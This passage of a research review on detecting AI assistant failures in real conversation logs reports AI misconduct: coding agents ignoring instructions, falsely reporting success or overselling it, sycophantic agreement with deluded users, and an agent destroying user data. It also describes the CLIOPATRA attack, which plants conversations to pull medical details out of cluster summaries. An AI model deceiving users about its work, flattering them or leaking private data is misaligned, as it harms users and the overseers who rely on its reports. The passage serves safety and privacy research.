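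Newer benchmarks cover some of this. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) uses a simulated developer who starts with incomplete instructions, reveals the rest gradually and criticises the agent's work. The strongest models completed roughly half as many tasks as they did with full instructions. But the benchmark scores the final code with the original tests, so an agent could give a false report along the way and still pass.

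#### Causes and costs

Tang and colleagues attributed 36% of the episodes to the agent's failure to follow a clear instruction, 15% to vague or ambiguous instructions and 11% to acting before it had gathered enough information. They could not determine the cause of another 27% from the log. These figures are among the study's less reliable ones, because two human annotators agreed on the cause in only 65% of a sample, and the model matched their final answer in 72%.

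In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% involved damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. In one, the agent changed the settings of a login system in a way that, according to the developer, destroyed existing users' data. When the developer complained, the agent proposed another change that would have deleted the data again.

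In the study, 91% of the problems visibly resolved in the logs required the developer to push back. The researchers included an episode only if the developer had objected, which makes this figure less striking. They would usually not count a mistake that an agent noticed and fixed before the developer said anything.

Even within this group, the failures varied with how people worked. Agents run from the command line broke stated rules in 49% of their episodes, compared with 32% for agents inside a code editor. Faulty code was nearly three times as common in the editor. The two settings also differed in their agents and tasks, so the interface may not be the cause. All the developers had chosen to publish their sessions, so people working on private company code may have different problems.

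Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. The share involving broken rules or false reports grew, while the share involving faulty code shrank. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than obedience or honest reporting, which are harder to measure. The overall fall could mean that agents improved or that developers checked the agents' work less carefully.

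### Failures that nobody complains about

Data from SWE-chat show that a lack of complaints can mislead. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the code that developers saved to their projects. The scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when an agent had written more than 99% of the code, compared with 0.12 when people had written all of it. Yet users of Claude Code pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, regardless of how much of the code the agent wrote. A search for pushback would therefore not have revealed that code written almost entirely by an agent had nearly four times as many new vulnerabilities per line as code written by people.

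Failures without complaints also seem to be common in ordinary chat. Of the 100,000 WildChat conversations that Potts and Sudhof studied, about 63,000 contained some kind of failure. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of those, and the failure was plainly visible in only 12%. The 79% is partly due to the 63% of conversations that had only one user message, which left no room for a complaint. In longer conversations, the share of failures with no overt sign from the user fell to 50%.

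Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the WildChat prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible. We can learn little from this about how users react to newer models, because the researchers used only conversations with a single user message and no user saw the new replies.

Users are sometimes satisfied with an assistant that is failing. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions to create several assistants. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer on a benchmark, the assistant told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, and an extremely sycophantic one was right 9% of the time. About 400 people then used the assistants to discuss politics or get feedback on emails. They rated the accurate assistant as less respectful and less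 satisfying than the others. They rated the extremely sycophantic one about the same as the model without special instructions, so their satisfaction would not have revealed a problem.

In other experiments, participants preferred sycophantic replies. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Claude users likewise gave high approval ratings to potentially disempowering conversations. If a chatbot tells a deluded user that their ideas will change history, the user's mood may improve for weeks, and a search for worsening mood would miss the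 case until something went wrong.

Sheahan says that OpenAI's method uses the user's mood only to choose which conversations to examine, and does not optimise for it. Users' reactions are an unreliable guide for training even apart from sycophancy. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried to improve models using the content of users' complaints. This helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

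### Some groups complain more than others

Differences in complaints between groups can also reflect how readily each group complains. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, had Claude rate how skilfully people used ChatGPT in a sample of about 27,000 WildChat conversations. Among the most skilled users, 64% of conversations contained a failure, and 59% of those failures were visible. Among the least skilled, the figures were 24% and 12%.

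Multiplying each pair gives the number of failures that a search for complaints could find, about 38 per 100 conversations with skilled users and 3 per 100 with unskilled ones. That is a thirteenfold difference, but the actual failure rates differed less than threefold, and skilled users attempted harder tasks. An analyst who counted only complaints would greatly exaggerate how much worse the model served skilled users, and might conclude that unskilled users had almost no problems.

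The link between skill and complaints is partly built into the method, because Claude judged users' skill from the same conversations and treated refining or questioning the AI's answers as signs of skill. The link persisted when Potts and Sudhof controlled for conversation length and task difficulty, but these controls don't remove the circularity.

Frequent interruptions don't always mean users are unhappy. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but also interrupted it more often, probably because they had learned when to step in.

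Comparing each user's messages with their own earlier ones can reduce such differences. A blunt message may mean more from someone who is usually chatty than from someone who is always blunt. Saito and colleagues found that including the previous user message improved most of the methods that looked for unusual messages, in one case from 20% to 33% on their scale. It did not help the models that classified messages as satisfied or dissatisfied.

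### Looking beyond reactions

An AI judge can look for bad behaviour directly, regardless of how the user responded. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies write new replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts, then asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned, without giving it a list of failures. No user had seen the replies, so the judge had no reactions to rely on. Such a judge would probably miss faults like the one in the Excel macro that deleted a user's data. As an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 may also have been too lenient towards OpenAI's models.

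Direct judging does not necessarily find more failures than looking for users' objections. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce built a judge to detect agents that oversold their success. Baumann and colleagues report that the judge found overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Tang and colleagues looked for developers' objections and found about 18 false reports per 100 sessions. The two projects covered partly different sessions and probably set different thresholds, so the gap doesn't show which method is more accurate. Running both methods on the same sessions would show which failures each one misses.

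Interviews can reveal harm that neither a judge nor a search for reactions would find, as they did with people who had been through delusional episodes. Nam and colleagues suggest using the mood of users' messages to recruit the most frustrated and most satisfied for interviews. Analysts looking for hidden failures should also invite users whose messages show no strong feeling, since beginners who accept wrong answers may well be among them. Analysts would need permission to contact people about their conversations, and some users would find the invitation intrusive.

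The simplest safeguard is to read a random sample from the same user group alongside the flagged conversations. An analyst with time for 600 conversations could read 300 of each, without knowing which were which, so that the flags don't influence their judgment. If a failure appears mainly in the random half, users are probably not reacting to it. The analyst can then write a question asking a judge to look for it in the rest of the group's logs. A sample this small can reveal common failures that users don't react to, but it may miss rarer ones.

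## Protecting the privacy of small groups

Companies that publish findings from private conversations usually leave out anything that only a few people did. For example, when Google studied how people used Gemini, its AI assistant, to make and edit images, it dropped every cluster with fewer than 50 conversations (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*). Such a rule protects individuals, but it also hides failures that affect few people.

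The invented group from earlier supplies 0.1% of conversations and encounters a failure in 5% of them. A sample of 250,000 conversations, the size of each study in Anthropic's pilot, would contain about 12 cases. With a minimum cluster size of 50, the analyst would see none of them, and would need about a million conversations to expect 50 cases. The analyst may not notice the gap, because Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to release, and the 12 cases could end up in a larger cluster whose description doesn't mention them.

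### Why removing names is not enough

Clio leaves identifying details out of its summaries and drops small clusters. Claude must also omit private information when it describes a cluster, and a model then removes any cluster whose description still contains some. Tamkin and colleagues count even facts that point to a village of 100 people or a business of 15 as private. They tested Clio on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final output.

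Suppose a summary describes a lighthouse keeper in her sixties who stopped taking lithium after a chatbot agreed that she was cured. Even without her name, her neighbours would recognise her and learn about her illness. A careful editor could remove her occupation and keep the fact that she stopped taking lithium, but a model that summarises thousands of conversations can't reliably tell which details would identify someone to their neighbours.

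Minimum cluster sizes help, because a description of 50 people's conversations will usually omit what was peculiar to one of them. But they don't hide what the people have in common. If a cluster consists of members of one local congregation, its description may reveal something about all of them, however many there are. Readers can also work out some of the hidden numbers. In Anthropic's example, a cluster has 100 conversations, 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, so the one remaining conversation must have had high frustration. Anthropic treats such an inference as a privacy harm only if it exposes a person, a small group or an organisation.

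### The CLIOPATRA attack

A minimum cluster size also relies on the accounts in a cluster belonging to separate people who aren't working together. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested what an attacker could learn by adding conversations to the data and reading the cluster descriptions. They ran a local copy of Clio on 1,000 WildChat conversations and used 100 artificial medical chats as targets to avoid exposing real patients. The attacker knew each imaginary patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to infer which of 47 diseases the patient had.

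The attacker recovered this medical history in up to 65% of cases, with nearly 100% precision. In the other cases, the attacker could tell that the attack had failed and made no guess. The precision is more worrying than the recovery rate because an attacker would know which answers to trust.

The 65% comes from a copy of Clio that ran on Qwen models, using prompts that Anthropic had not designed for them. With Claude models, the attacker succeeded in 17% of cases and made no mistakes. Larger datasets gave more protection. An attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded against the Claude version in 26% of cases among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. This is a problem for small-group research, because a search limited to one group will often cover thousands of conversations instead of hundreds of thousands.

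The automated safeguards performed poorly. Even without an attack, Claude Haiku 3 left the disease in 49% of its summaries and the person's gender in 53%, although it had been told to remove identifying information. Annamalai and colleagues also ran the final privacy check on 163 cluster descriptions from which the attacker had learned a disease. The checking model flagged none of them and gave more than half of them the best possible score. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or places and that age and gender are common information.

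In another test, the attacker also recovered secret access keys from 56 of 100 artificial coding chats, although these chats included an instruction to the assistant to reproduce the key exactly.

The main tests omitted the final privacy check, which the researchers tested separately. They also omitted the manual review that Anthropic does before releasing data. One of the three researchers, Peter Kairouz, works at Google and helped develop two of the alternatives described below. Neither point is a reason to dismiss the leaks, but the experiment does not show that anyone has extracted information from Anthropic's real system.

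### Anthropic's response and its outside audit

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic. The company acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible the attack was, and described measures it was exploring, including better filters for sensitive details and tighter limits on access to the tool. The researchers doubt these measures will be enough, because filters miss things and attackers can adapt.

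Specialists from Imperial College London audited Anthropic's pilot and failed to identify any users. They had the clusters, a list of the harms to look for, $1,000 of Claude credits and two weeks. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic doesn't consider this a breach, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially. That will make the data safer, but it will also hide more of the failures that affect few people.

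The company considers planted conversations possible but impractical. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant them or what the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling, form a cluster, and pass automated and human review.

Annamalai and colleagues object that the outside researchers, and people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. Anthropic's analysis considers planted conversations and dishonest researchers separately, but not a researcher who plants conversations. The audit couldn't test this case either, because the Imperial team received finished results and couldn't add anything beforehand.

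However, random sampling protects people more than the objection suggests. In the CLIOPATRA experiments, the target's chat was always in the data. If a study sampled one conversation in 1,000, a particular conversation would have a 0.1% chance of being included, and planting other conversations would not raise that chance. The protection largely disappears if an analyst collects every conversation from a small group, as a search for rare failures might require. Such a study needs its own audit, in which auditors plant conversations before the analysis begins.

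### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy replaces judgments about what looks identifying with a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the results. It works by adding random noise. Call the analysis M, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

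Pr[M(D) in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in E] + δ.

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can raise the probability of any result. At ε = 1, one record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, which is almost no limit. The second parameter, δ (delta), is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. The guarantee holds regardless of what an attacker already knows or which other conversations the attacker has added.

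Suppose an analyst wants to publish a list of themes, each user contributes to only one theme, ε is 1 and δ is one in a million. A standard method counts the users for each theme, adds a random whole number to the count, and releases the theme only if the total exceeds a threshold. The formula for the threshold, rounded up, is

(1/ε) × ln[(e^ε + 2δ − 1) / ((e^ε + 1) × δ)],

which here gives 13.04, so the threshold is 14. The noise lies between −14 and 14 and is usually close to zero.

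| Users who share the theme | Chance of release |
|---|---|
| 1 | Less than one in a million |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 12 | 4% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 20 | 99.8% |
| 200 | 100% |

The hypothetical failure with 12 cases would therefore almost certainly stay hidden, even if each case came from a different user. But a sample of 400,000 conversations would contain about 20 cases, which would nearly always be enough to reveal the failure. In this simple case, a formal guarantee hides less than Google's minimum of 50.

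Real analyses need a higher threshold because they publish more than one fact about each person. If every user could contribute to five themes under the same overall limit, the threshold would rise from 14 to 66. Cases also count together towards the threshold only if they receive the same label, and an unfamiliar failure may get a different description each time.

### Urania and what it loses

Google researchers built a system similar to Clio that meets this standard. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe how it works:

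1. The system summarises and embeds each conversation, as Clio does.
2. A noisy version of k-means chooses the cluster centres.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that fall below a minimum.
4. A model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent.
5. A model describes the cluster from those keywords alone.

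The model that writes the description can't repeat anyone's story because it is never given a conversation. The researchers can build the keyword list from public conversations, or from private ones with noise added.

The guarantee makes the results much less detailed. The researchers ran Urania on public chatbot conversations and compared its topics with those found by an ordinary Clio-like system. Urania found 72% of those topics with the weakest privacy setting and only 8% with the strongest. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting was not very strict, since its separate ε values add up to about 5.

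AI judges nevertheless preferred Urania's summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence of their quality, because both systems scored below 1.4 out of 5 when a judge rated them separately. In one conversation, the user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The ordinary system labeled it "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania labeled it "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues explain that the keyword list may not include a word such as "Russian". A search for unanticipated failures would often have this problem, since nobody knows in advance which words the list needs.

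Urania also reduced the damage from CLIOPATRA, though not at every setting. Against the copies of Clio, every disease the attacker named in this test was correct. Against Urania, 15% to 51% were correct with ε = 25 and 58% to 100% with ε = 50, depending on the model. Annamalai and colleagues chose these loose settings for comparison and consider them inadequate for real use.

Another weakness of Urania's guarantee is that it covers each conversation rather than each person. The 19 people in the Stanford study of delusions averaged about 250 conversations each. If all 250 of a person's conversations were in the data, the guaranteed limit on ε for that person would be 250 times as high. Heavy users, who include some of the people this research most needs to study, are therefore less protected than the published figure implies.

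### What the 2026 systems add

Tucker-Ray and colleagues' image study, which used Urania, shows that a much stricter limit is practical with enough data. They analysed 2.1 million conversations with a total ε of at most 0.04 per conversation and still obtained about 800 clusters. Some were quite specific, such as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores".

The study could not have found misalignment, however, because it covered users' requests, not Gemini's responses. It also removed conversations that fit none of its categories, and an unanticipated failure might well be among them. Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not check the labels against the original text or see whether a user came back later with the same problem.

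Calliope, another Google system, avoids embeddings (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026, *CALLIOPE*). It has a model pick keywords from each conversation, discards the rare ones using the noisy threshold, and has a model propose themes from the rest. Under strict privacy, Calliope's themes become broader but still make sense, while Urania's clusters become partly random. Analysts can also apply the privacy guarantee to a whole person instead of a single conversation. But if no keywords survive, the model proposes themes from its general knowledge, and an analyst might mistake these for something found in the logs.

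*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from questions that the analyst writes in advance. It identifies which attributes the questions need, sorts each conversation into categories, and releases a table of artificial records. These records roughly preserve how the attributes occur together, but none describes a real person. An analyst could use such a table to see whether an assistant encourages risky behaviour more often when users mention an eating disorder, which Urania's cluster descriptions couldn't show directly.

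In tests on WildChat, an AI agent answered 53% to 63% of factual questions correctly with only SHIP's table, and 6% to 7% with Urania's output. The comparison favours SHIP because it had the questions beforehand, and the researchers say how they built the reference answers may also have helped it.

SHIP is less suited to discovery. Rare categories tend to fall below its privacy threshold, so a model generates extra ones from its general knowledge. SHIP also failed to recover long sequences of topics within a conversation, which limits its use for studying failures that develop over many turns. Chen and colleagues leave discovering unanticipated patterns to future work. For now, SHIP looks more useful for measuring a failure that someone has already described.

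### Ways to study a group that is too small

Collecting data for longer keeps the protection and eventually yields enough cases of a rare failure. In the running example, a minimum of 100 cases would require about two million conversations. If collecting them took a year instead of two months, people would keep encountering the failure in the meantime, and the developer might have replaced the model by then. The company would also have to store sensitive conversations for longer. Waiting is reasonable for a minor failure, but not for one that encourages suicide.

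Broader themes pass the threshold sooner but can hide the failure. If the 12 cases involve advice to stop taking medication, an analyst could add them to a large cluster about health, but the cluster's description would then be about ordinary health questions.

Reading the original text with specific consent avoids both problems. Even if half of the 12 users refused, the conversations of the other six could show clearly what went wrong. Researchers should also get participants' approval before publishing any passage, because someone who lets a researcher read a conversation may not expect their family to recognise it in print.

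When people can't or won't respond, the main option is a secure room, a physical or online workspace where approved people can read the conversations but can't take copies away, and where someone checks whatever they want to publish. Reading conversations without specific consent is still intrusive, so the room needs strict limits on who may enter and why.

Anthropic already does something similar to catch users who break its rules. The safety version of Clio also skips the automated privacy check, and Tamkin and colleagues report that staff review flagged conversations in a secure environment. The same arrangement could work for finding the model's own failures. But if only employees have access, outsiders must trust the company to report what it finds. Anthropic also admits that errors in the pilot were hard to catch without access to the conversations.

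Admitting independent researchers to the secure room would help, though it would slow the work somewhat. Anthropic already found its pilot slow, and says the studies would have been infeasible if its partners had needed a privacy review each time they revised their questions. In the room, researchers could revise their questions freely and submit only their conclusions for review.

The best way to study a serious failure in a small group is probably to analyze the conversations in a secure environment, with low or no minimum group sizes inside it and strict rules about what leaves. The published account can describe what the model did, such as agreeing when users say they no longer need lithium, and illustrate it with an invented conversation. It can leave out identifying details, such as that one user is a lighthouse keeper. Differential privacy can also protect the public statistics, as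 long as nobody treats a missing theme as evidence that the failure doesn't exist.

### Harm to the group itself

A study can protect each user's privacy and still harm the group. Suppose it finds that people with bipolar disorder often persuade a chatbot to endorse their delusions. An employer who reads this may become more suspicious of anyone with the diagnosis, including people who have never used a chatbot. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because it limits how much any one person's data can change the result, and the finding would be much the same without any one user's data.

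Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that totals can reveal sensitive facts about a community without exposing any individual, and in 2024 Clio did not support analysis by geography. Under the privacy rules for Anthropic's pilot, a group-level pattern is a harm only if the group is so small that belonging to it exposes someone. Anthropic says the people who design and approve a study should handle other concerns about groups. This division is sensible because a rule against publishing group patterns would prevent most useful research, but it allows a study to pass a privacy audit without anyone having considered whether its findings could stigmatize a group.

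Google's image study ranks countries by how often users asked Gemini to change someone's clothing, with Bangladesh first at 35.2%. The requests could be for shop photographs or football shirts, but a hostile reader could present the figure as evidence that people there make indecent pictures. Tucker-Ray and colleagues caution that differences between countries could reflect local trends, holidays or who uses Gemini, but readers may miss that warning if someone shares the table alone.

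Researchers can reduce this risk by making the model the subject of the finding. "The assistant endorses delusions when users describe them over many messages" identifies a fault the developer can correct, while "bipolar users have delusional conversations" encourages people to avoid those users. Researchers sometimes still need to name the group, because its members and their doctors may need a warning. People from the group should be able to review the wording and propose changes before publication. They may also foresee consequences that a privacy team would miss, such as a company responding to the finding by making its assistant refuse to discuss the illness at all.

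## Correcting for sampling bias and estimating rates

Many conversations with a company's assistant never reach the sample, even when an analyst has full access to the company's logs. This matters little for discovering new failures, because a single harmful reply from any conversation is enough. But to claim that a failure occurs in 2% of conversations with people in crisis, the analyst needs to know which people in crisis are missing and whether their conversations went better or worse than the sampled ones.

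Drug safety researchers face the same problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) reports that regulatory guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs. The same advice applies to the transcripts that people send to SPIRALS.

### Who is missing from OpenAI's sample

Williams and colleagues list what they excluded from the 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in which they measured failure rates, but not how large each exclusion was. The right-hand column below is a guess about who is under-represented as a result.

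| What OpenAI left out | Who may be under-represented |
|---|---|
| Users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models | People who worry about privacy |
| Temporary Chats, which don't appear in the user's history | People with something they want to keep secret |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Employees of large organisations |
| Traffic through the API, which connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models | Users of apps built by those companies |
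| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Software developers |
| Conversations with file attachments | People who upload spreadsheets, contracts or medical results |

OpenAI excluded the attachments because its data-preparation software couldn't handle them. It also excluded its own employees and studied only models that reason before they answer. A separate experiment did cover Codex, but used only work by OpenAI employees.

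The exclusions likely affect both developers and people in crisis. Developers do much of their work through Codex or the API, and someone ashamed of suicidal thoughts may well choose a Temporary Chat. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates best describe the traffic that remained after the exclusions.

An analyst can calculate how much missing conversations could change a group's estimated failure rate. Suppose that 30% of a group's conversations are missing and that the failure rate in the other 70% is 2%. The group's true rate would be 1.4% if none of the missing conversations contained failures and 31.4% if all of them did. If failures were three times as common in the missing conversations, the true rate would be 3.2%. Analysts should publish a few such scenarios, because an ordinary margin of error accounts only for chance in drawing the sample.

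Williams and colleagues sampled user messages at random, so a long conversation was more likely to be included than a short one, and their rates are per reply. Even a low rate per reply can be serious for people who talk to a chatbot for hours. If a model fails in 1 of every 1,000 replies, and each failure is independent, a person who receives 50 replies has about a 5% chance of encountering at least one failure.

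### People who quit, and people who dominate the data

Some studies deliberately exclude light users. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected the chat histories of 300 people and required each to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) dropped Bing Copilot users with fewer than five conversations, to avoid people who had only tried it once or twice. These rules suit research on habits, but they remove anyone who stopped using the assistant early because they were disappointed with it.

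For example, suppose 100 of a group's 1,000 users encounter a serious failure in their first week, and half of them leave. A study that requires 90 days of activity would find 50 affected users among the remaining 950, or about 5%, when the true figure is 10%. Hammad and colleagues describe the same problem in drug trials, where patients may drop out for reasons related to the outcome.

Leaving out languages can remove particular kinds of conversation as well as particular people. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) covers 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It found that users increasingly combined a practical request with a personal disclosure, and that these conversations had grown to at least a fifth of use. They were less likely than other conversations to be in the country's dominant language, so a study that kept only that language would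 lose a disproportionate share of them.

Content filters can also bias a sample. According to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), the non-toxic release of WildChat-4.8M, a larger version of WildChat, excludes conversations flagged as toxic. This makes the release a poor source for estimating how often a model handles abuse badly.

Other sources are heavily over-represented. Hicke and Tomlinson removed just 3,099 suspicious or unusually busy IP addresses from WildChat-4.8M, which eliminated 677,000 conversations, about 21% of the total. If a few of those addresses belonged to automated scripts that kept triggering the same failure, the rate per conversation would mostly reflect those scripts. Reporting the share of users affected as well as the share of conversations would help reveal this.

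### How well WildChat predicts private logs

Outside researchers can't measure failure rates in ChatGPT's private logs, so OpenAI tested whether WildChat, a set of conversations from volunteers who received free access, could be used instead. Sheahan and Carroll randomly sampled about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had five OpenAI models write new final replies. An AI judge checked the replies for 19 kinds of failure, from hateful content to false claims of working in the background. The researchers then compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT traffic.

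Predictions from WildChat were typically wrong by a factor of about three. About 95% were within a factor of 11, so a prediction of 10 failures per 100,000 replies could mean a true rate of 1 or 100. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65, but this is limited evidence of accuracy. The rates spanned four orders of magnitude, so even a dataset that could only separate common failures from rare ones would produce a positive correlation.

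In a related test on three models, Williams and colleagues found that estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat was less useful for comparing models. Its estimates correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll connected six categories with agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task, and put the errors in these at about 37 times those in the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with an overall error of about threefold unless they averaged the errors differently for the two figures, perhaps in a way that gave a few very large errors a lot of weight. The six categories include lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, but also fabricating facts and concealing uncertainty, both of which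 occur in ordinary chat.

An outside researcher would also lack access to the models' private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the judge, the average error across the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

The test also can't show that either set of rates is correct. Both sets came from the same measurement system, so if its judge tends to mistake sarcasm for harassment, it would probably inflate both rates and they would still agree. Because the private data came from ChatGPT, the results may not apply to Codex or to apps that use the API.

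#### Why accuracy on average can hide a group

The invented group from earlier accounts for 0.1% of traffic and has a 5% failure rate. If the failure also occurs in 5 per 100,000 conversations with everyone else, the overall rate is about 10 per 100,000. If nobody in WildChat belongs to the group, an estimate from WildChat would be 5 per 100,000.

That prediction is off by a factor of two, which is better than WildChat's typical error, so it would count as a success even though it misses a group in which the failure is a thousand times as common. To find out whether WildChat predicts the group's failure rate, OpenAI would have to identify the group in both datasets and compare its rates. Even if the group supplied its full 0.1% of WildChat, a sample of 100,000 conversations would contain only about 100 from the group.

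Rates can also go out of date quickly. Williams and colleagues found that the typical failure rate varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, but it is still risky to treat a rate measured over one fortnight as a permanent property of a model.

### What it means to find nothing

If a failure occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of finding no cases in N independent conversations is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. Finding no cases therefore puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three.

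| Conversations without a case | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

When we apply the rule to a group, N must be the number of sampled conversations from that group. A random sample of 1.3 million conversations would contain about 1,300 from a group that supplies 0.1% of traffic. If none of those 1,300 contained the failure, we could conclude only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 430 of the group's conversations.

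The limit may still be too high to be reassuring. Hammad and colleagues give the example of a drug trial with 3,000 patient-years of observation and no liver failure. The rule puts the upper limit at 1 case per 1,000 patient-years. If liver failure normally occurs once per 100,000 patient-years, the drug could make it almost 100 times as common without contradicting the trial.

Conversations from the same person aren't independent, so the upper limit is too low if N counts every conversation. If 2,000 conversations come from 100 people, and the failure depends mainly on something about the person, it is safer to set N at 100. The upper limit is then 3% of people, and the additional conversations from each person add little information.

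#### When the search itself is weak

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If a judge finds no cases in N conversations but catches only a fraction s of real cases, the upper limit on the true rate rises from 3/N to 3/(N × s). With 2,000 conversations and a judge that catches 20% of cases, the limit is 0.75% instead of 0.15%.

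In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe how their company tested a coffee brand's ordering assistant in 100 artificial conversations. An automated check passed all 100, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 defects, such as mishandled order confirmations. An analyst who trusted the check would have used the rule of three to put the failure rate below 3%.

The AI judge in that system wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of a larger set of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had no category for most of these problems, and the check that could block a release didn't use the judge's scores. This was a small study by one company, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere, but any developer could make the same mistake.

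Silence from users who seldom complain is also weak evidence that nothing went wrong. *Missing data as data* similarly notes that a lack of reported burglaries in a city means little if only 10% of residents have answered.

#### OpenAI's limit for unknown failures

Williams and colleagues used a stricter calculation than the rule of three when they looked for new kinds of failure in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. They assumed their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten such kinds. This gave a detection limit of 0.00286%, or about 20 expected cases, compared with about 0.0004% under the rule of three.

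The audit found no new kinds of failure. But a failure confined to a group that produces 0.1% of traffic could affect almost 3% of that group's conversations and remain below the limit. The assumption that the audit would detect ten scattered cases also has little support, because the researchers' main evidence is that the method would have caught calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

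A judge can miss real failures and flag harmless conversations. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves unflagged. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations contains a failure, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In 100,000 conversations, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
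|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the failure | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Does not contain it | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The judge flags 1.09% of conversations, almost 11 times the true rate, and only about 8% of its flags are correct. Although its specificity is 99%, there are so many harmless conversations that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the failures.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

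true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is the true rate. The analyst can't tell from the formula which 90 of the 1,089 flags are correct.

#### When the judge is less accurate for one group

The correction depends on the judge making the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates in the conversations that people labelled to test it and in the conversations under study. The failure may be more common in one set than in the other.

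That may not be true of a group such as people in crisis. A judge could easily mistake a sympathetic reply for one that encourages emotional dependence, and distressing conversations would contain more sympathetic replies. The table below shows what happens if the true rate is 0.1% and the sensitivity is 90%, but the analyst wrongly assumes a specificity of 99%.

| Real specificity in the group | Flagged rate | "Corrected" rate |
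|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 0.59% | −0.46% |
| 99% | 1.09% | 0.10% |
| 98% | 2.09% | 1.22% |
| 97% | 3.09% | 2.34% |

If specificity is 98% in the group and 99% elsewhere, an analyst who assumes 99% for both would conclude that the failure is 12 times as common in the group when there is no difference. If specificity is higher than assumed, the estimated rate can be negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that this happens whenever the flagged rate is lower than the assumed rate of false alarms. The analyst can see that a negative rate is wrong, but the mistaken estimate of 1.22% looks plausible.

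*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that a judge's accuracy can vary greatly with the material it judges. Fiedler measured a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the correction, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.64 and 0.67 when it judged two models' answers to maths questions, but 0.18 and 0.53 on their answers to biology questions.

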